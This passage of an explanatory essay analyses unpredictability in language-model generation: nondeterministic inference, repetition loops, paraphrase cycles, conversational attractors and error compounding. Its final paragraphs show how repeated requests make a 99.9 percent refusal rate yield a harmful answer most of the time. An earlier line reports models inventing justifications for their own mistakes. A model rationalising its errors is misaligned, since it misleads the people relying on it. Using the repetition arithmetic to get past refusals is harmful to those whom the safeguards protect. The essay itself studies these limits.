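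He and colleagues rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The change made the software slower, and in a separate test 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. In tests of 50 runs each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one per test.

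More precise arithmetic also helps because it makes the errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The texts diverged for over 90 percent of the mathematics problems in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but for only 2.2 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32 kept the divergence rate below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than doing everything in 32 bits.

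Extra precision makes near-ties less likely to change which word the model picks. Adding the numbers in a fixed order removes the rounding differences between runs, but only on the same type of hardware with the same version of the software. A forecaster who controls the hardware and software can predict every word by running a copy of the model, so this unpredictability comes from how companies run their models rather than from a limit on prediction in principle.

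### Why the jump is not exponential growth

Jaca and colleagues looked more closely at how texts diverge in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made a tiny random change to the numbers that represent the prompt, then compared the result with other runs at temperature zero. In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs at first wrote the same tokens and differed only in the model's internal states, where the difference sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the distance between the internal states quickly rose to near its maximum.

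In the logistic map, a gap of 0.001 grows to 0.01 and then 0.1 before reaching full size, and each stage takes about the same number of steps. Two texts have no such intermediate stages, because they cannot differ by less than one token. This makes a Lyapunov exponent hard to define, because it describes the growth of arbitrarily small differences. The texts are identical until the first changed token, and soon afterward they differ too much for the difference to grow much further. The averaged-output loop that Jones studied avoids this problem because averages can differ by any amount.

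Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distance between internal states, but they report that the curves generally fit poorly. They also acknowledge that the discreteness of tokens "prevents a robust global estimate of the maximal Lyapunov exponent". Instead, they count the tokens until two runs first differ. Farid likewise lists the Lyapunov exponent of text generation among the quantities nobody has measured.

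The distinction affects how much a forecaster gains from more precise arithmetic. In the logistic map at r = 4, making the initial error ten times smaller extends the forecast by only about 3.3 steps. In a language model, if the top token's lead over the runner-up is about equally likely to take any very small value, rounding errors ten times smaller would flip about a tenth as many choices, and the first changed token would typically come about ten times later. Yuan and colleagues report results that point in this direction, although they didn't test whether the gain is exactly proportional.

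Text generation can erase a small difference, which chaotic systems typically do not. Jaca and colleagues limited how many of the preceding tokens the model could use. With very short limits, the two runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate limits, they never diverged, because the altered part of the prompt passed outside the limit before any generated token had changed, and from then on the model had the same input in both runs. Choosing a token discards small differences, much as a digital chip restores each voltage to its proper level. When the limit was long enough to keep the prompt in the input, the runs diverged, but later than with very short limits.

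The paper concludes that language models show the hallmarks of chaos. In its experiments, a tiny change can produce a completely different text while the model's internal state stays within bounds. But the experiments don't show that small differences grow exponentially on average, which is part of what chaos means for the logistic map. The experiments with generated text covered only one model.

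### How a model gets stuck on a phrase

Feedback can also make text too predictable. Like any deterministic system with finite memory, a model with a limited context must eventually repeat itself at temperature zero. Small models start repeating long before they run out of states. Farid used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens each, and 37 of the texts ended in a loop. The repeated passages were 4 to 53 tokens long.

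Above temperature zero, the software chooses each token with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If the token that continues the loop leads a rival by Δ, the rival is

e^(−Δ/T)

times as likely. Chemists use the same formula, the Arrhenius law, to describe how often molecules have enough energy to react. In the loop, the lead Δ plays the part of the energy barrier.

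The barrier grows while the model is stuck, because each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context and makes a further repetition more probable. Farid measured the smallest lead in each cycle, which is where the loop is easiest to leave. The first two columns below give the median for GPT-2. The others apply the formula to a single rival token:

| Cycle | Smallest lead | Chance of leaving at T = 0.3 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 1 |
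|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 23% | 33% | 41% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.0006% | 0.07% | 2.6% |

Real loops have several exits, so the model leaves them more often than this. Farid tested the law by calculating how the chance of escape changed with temperature and inferring the barrier from that change. For 22 loops in GPT-2, the inferred barrier typically differed from the measured lead by about 7 percent.

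The barrier eventually levels off, typically at about 4.2 in GPT-2. Escape is then certain in the long run at any temperature above zero, but it may take longer than the text lasts. If the chance of leaving is r in each cycle, the chance of staying for N cycles is (1 − r)^N, which is one half when r is about ln 2/N. If there are m equally close exits, r is about m·e^(−Δ/T), so the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of lasting N cycles is

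T = Δ / ln(m·N / ln 2)

A curve of this form matched Farid's calculations for GPT-2 to within 0.01. The temperature fell from 0.67 for a single cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

Software that excludes improbable tokens can make it impossible to leave a loop. A common rule keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95 percent. Once each token in the loop has a probability above 95 percent, the rule excludes every alternative.

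Raising the temperature ends the loops but soon produces nonsense. GPT-2 wrote coherent text in 82 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.8, but in fewer than 25 percent at 0.6 or 0.9. Farid judged coherence by how repetitive a text was and how low a probability another model assigned to it, without assessing its meaning. Among related models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had higher barriers but a wider range of usable temperatures.

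A small reasoning model got stuck in a different way. Farid gave it 18 mathematics problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens. At a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, never repeating itself exactly, and it reached the limit on 13 of the problems.

### Paraphrases and conversations that settle

Longer loops can pass whole texts back to a model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, is "a safeguard to prevent" a majority from "dominating" the minority in rounds 7 and 9. In round 8, it is "a protection to stop" a majority from "overpowering" the minority.

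Wang and colleagues measured how closely each version matched the one from two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. For English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. Versions two rounds apart were more alike than consecutive ones, which indicates alternation. A high score alone wouldn't prove a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would also score 1.

A likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is usually a good paraphrase of B. When each is also the model's most probable rewording of the other, the model will switch between them. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished or clarified a text. The cycles also persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models.

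Higher temperatures made the versions differ more. The main experiment, at a temperature of 0.6, was still less random than ordinary use because the researchers generated ten paraphrases in each round and passed on only the most probable one. With a single random paraphrase per round, the text might not settle as firmly.

Conversations between copies of the same model also drift in recognisable directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares early and late turns from seven selected conversations. Two Claude Haiku models increasingly questioned and qualified their own exchange, Claude Opus moved towards symbolic reflection, and the Gemini and GPT-4o mini conversations turned into mutual praise. Nemotron repeated slogans with growing certainty, and GPT-4.1 nano eventually restated the same point in a fixed pattern. Because these conversations were selected,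 they don't show how common the patterns are.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked conversations by converting each message into numbers that represent its meaning. For each model, conversations run with different random seeds ended in a similar region of the space these numbers define, with some overlap between models. The paper also looked for the "spiritual bliss attractor", a known pattern in which models turn to spiritual or meditative language and then to strings of symbols. Four models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached this stage before the conversation was half over and stayed there.

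An attractor is a region that trajectories move towards from elsewhere and then stay in. Whether the conversations move towards a region is harder to judge here than whether they stay in it, because each model's conversations also began in a similar region. Starting them from very different topics would be a stronger test. The classification also relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the study. Still, someone who knows which model is talking to itself can make a reasonable guess about the tone and themes of its hundredth message, though they can't predict any of its sentences.

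### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that feedback makes long answers from language models unreliable. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and the text never returns. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a 500-token answer contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this problem without a major change to how language models work.

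The calculation is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may make many mistakes in one answer and none in the next. At an error rate of 1 percent, a 500-token answer contains five errors on average. If one answer in ten contains 50 errors and the others contain none, the average is still five, but 90 percent of the answers are correct.

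Errors are also not always irreversible. A model can notice a mistake in what it has written and correct it. Suppose that after an error, each further token has a probability r of bringing the text back on track. If p(t) is the chance that the text is on track after t tokens, then

p(t+1) = (1 − e)·p(t) + r·(1 − p(t))

This is an iterated map with a fixed point at r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the chance settles at about 91 percent and stays there as the text grows. With r = 0.001 it settles at 9 percent, and with r = 0 the result is LeCun's formula. So whether errors ruin a long text depends on how often the model makes them compared with how often it repairs them.

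Some evidence supports LeCun's concern that recovery can fail. Farid cites studies in which errors compounded during multi-step reasoning, and in which models invented justifications for their earlier mistakes. Repetition loops are a clear example, since they become harder to escape the longer they last. The small reasoning model that kept rephrasing the same step was failing to move on more than it was making new errors.

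But by late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which does not fit the pessimistic numbers. Suppose such a task takes 100,000 tokens. With an error rate of 1 percent per token and no recovery, the chance of success would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁶. To succeed half the time, an agent could average only one unrepaired error per 144,000 tokens. Agents don't need to write that accurately, because they can run their programs, read the error messages and try again. This repeated correction works as it does for the chaotic logistic map.

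The formula can still work if e counts only errors that the agent never repairs. Longer tasks do offer more opportunities for such errors. But then nobody can calculate e from how often the model writes a wrong token, and nobody can use the formula to predict anything until someone has measured how often whole tasks fail.

### Predicting answers instead of wording

Different wordings can lead to the same result, so someone who can't predict a text may still predict what it achieves. Du and colleagues ran a model with 3 billion parameters in two number formats on the same programming problems. The two texts were identical in only 26.2 percent of cases, but they gave the same test result in 97.6 percent. The model solved about half of the problems, so the agreement was not simply due to both versions always failing.

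The same model's answers to 100 mathematics problems were less stable. It solved 9 problems only in the first format and 10 only in the second, so its accuracy barely changed, from 27 to 28 percent. Gains and losses also nearly cancel between networks trained from different seeds. Another 3-billion-parameter model solved 66 percent of the problems, and only 2 percent of its answers changed between correct and incorrect. Single answers can therefore be harder to predict for one model than for another, even when both have stable accuracy.

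A small test can make accuracy look much less predictable than it is. Yuan and colleagues found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied across the 12 hardware settings with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on 30 competition problems, but only 1.04 points on 500 problems. If the model had an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems, independently in every run, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The length of its answers was far harder to predict, typically varying by about 9,000 tokens between settings on the competition problems, so a forecast of accuracy is little help in predicting how long the model will run.

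One can also forecast a refusal without knowing its wording. Suppose a model refuses a certain dangerous request with a probability of 99.9 percent, and its choice between two opening tokens determines whether it refuses. At a temperature of 1, rounding errors of the size Du and colleagues measured would typically change the odds by about 4 percent, so the probability would stay between 99.89 and 99.91 percent. At temperature zero, if refusing and complying are almost tied, the response could depend on how busy the server is, and a tester who sends the request only once would not notice.

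A predictable refusal rate does not guarantee that a model will refuse every time. LeCun's formula does apply to repeated requests, because separate conversations with fresh random numbers are independent and a harmful answer cannot be taken back once someone has read it. If the model refuses a request 99.9 percent of the time and a person sends that request 1,000 times, the chance that the model refuses every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The person would have a 63 percent chance of getting the answer at least once, even if a tester could forecast the refusal rate almost perfectly.
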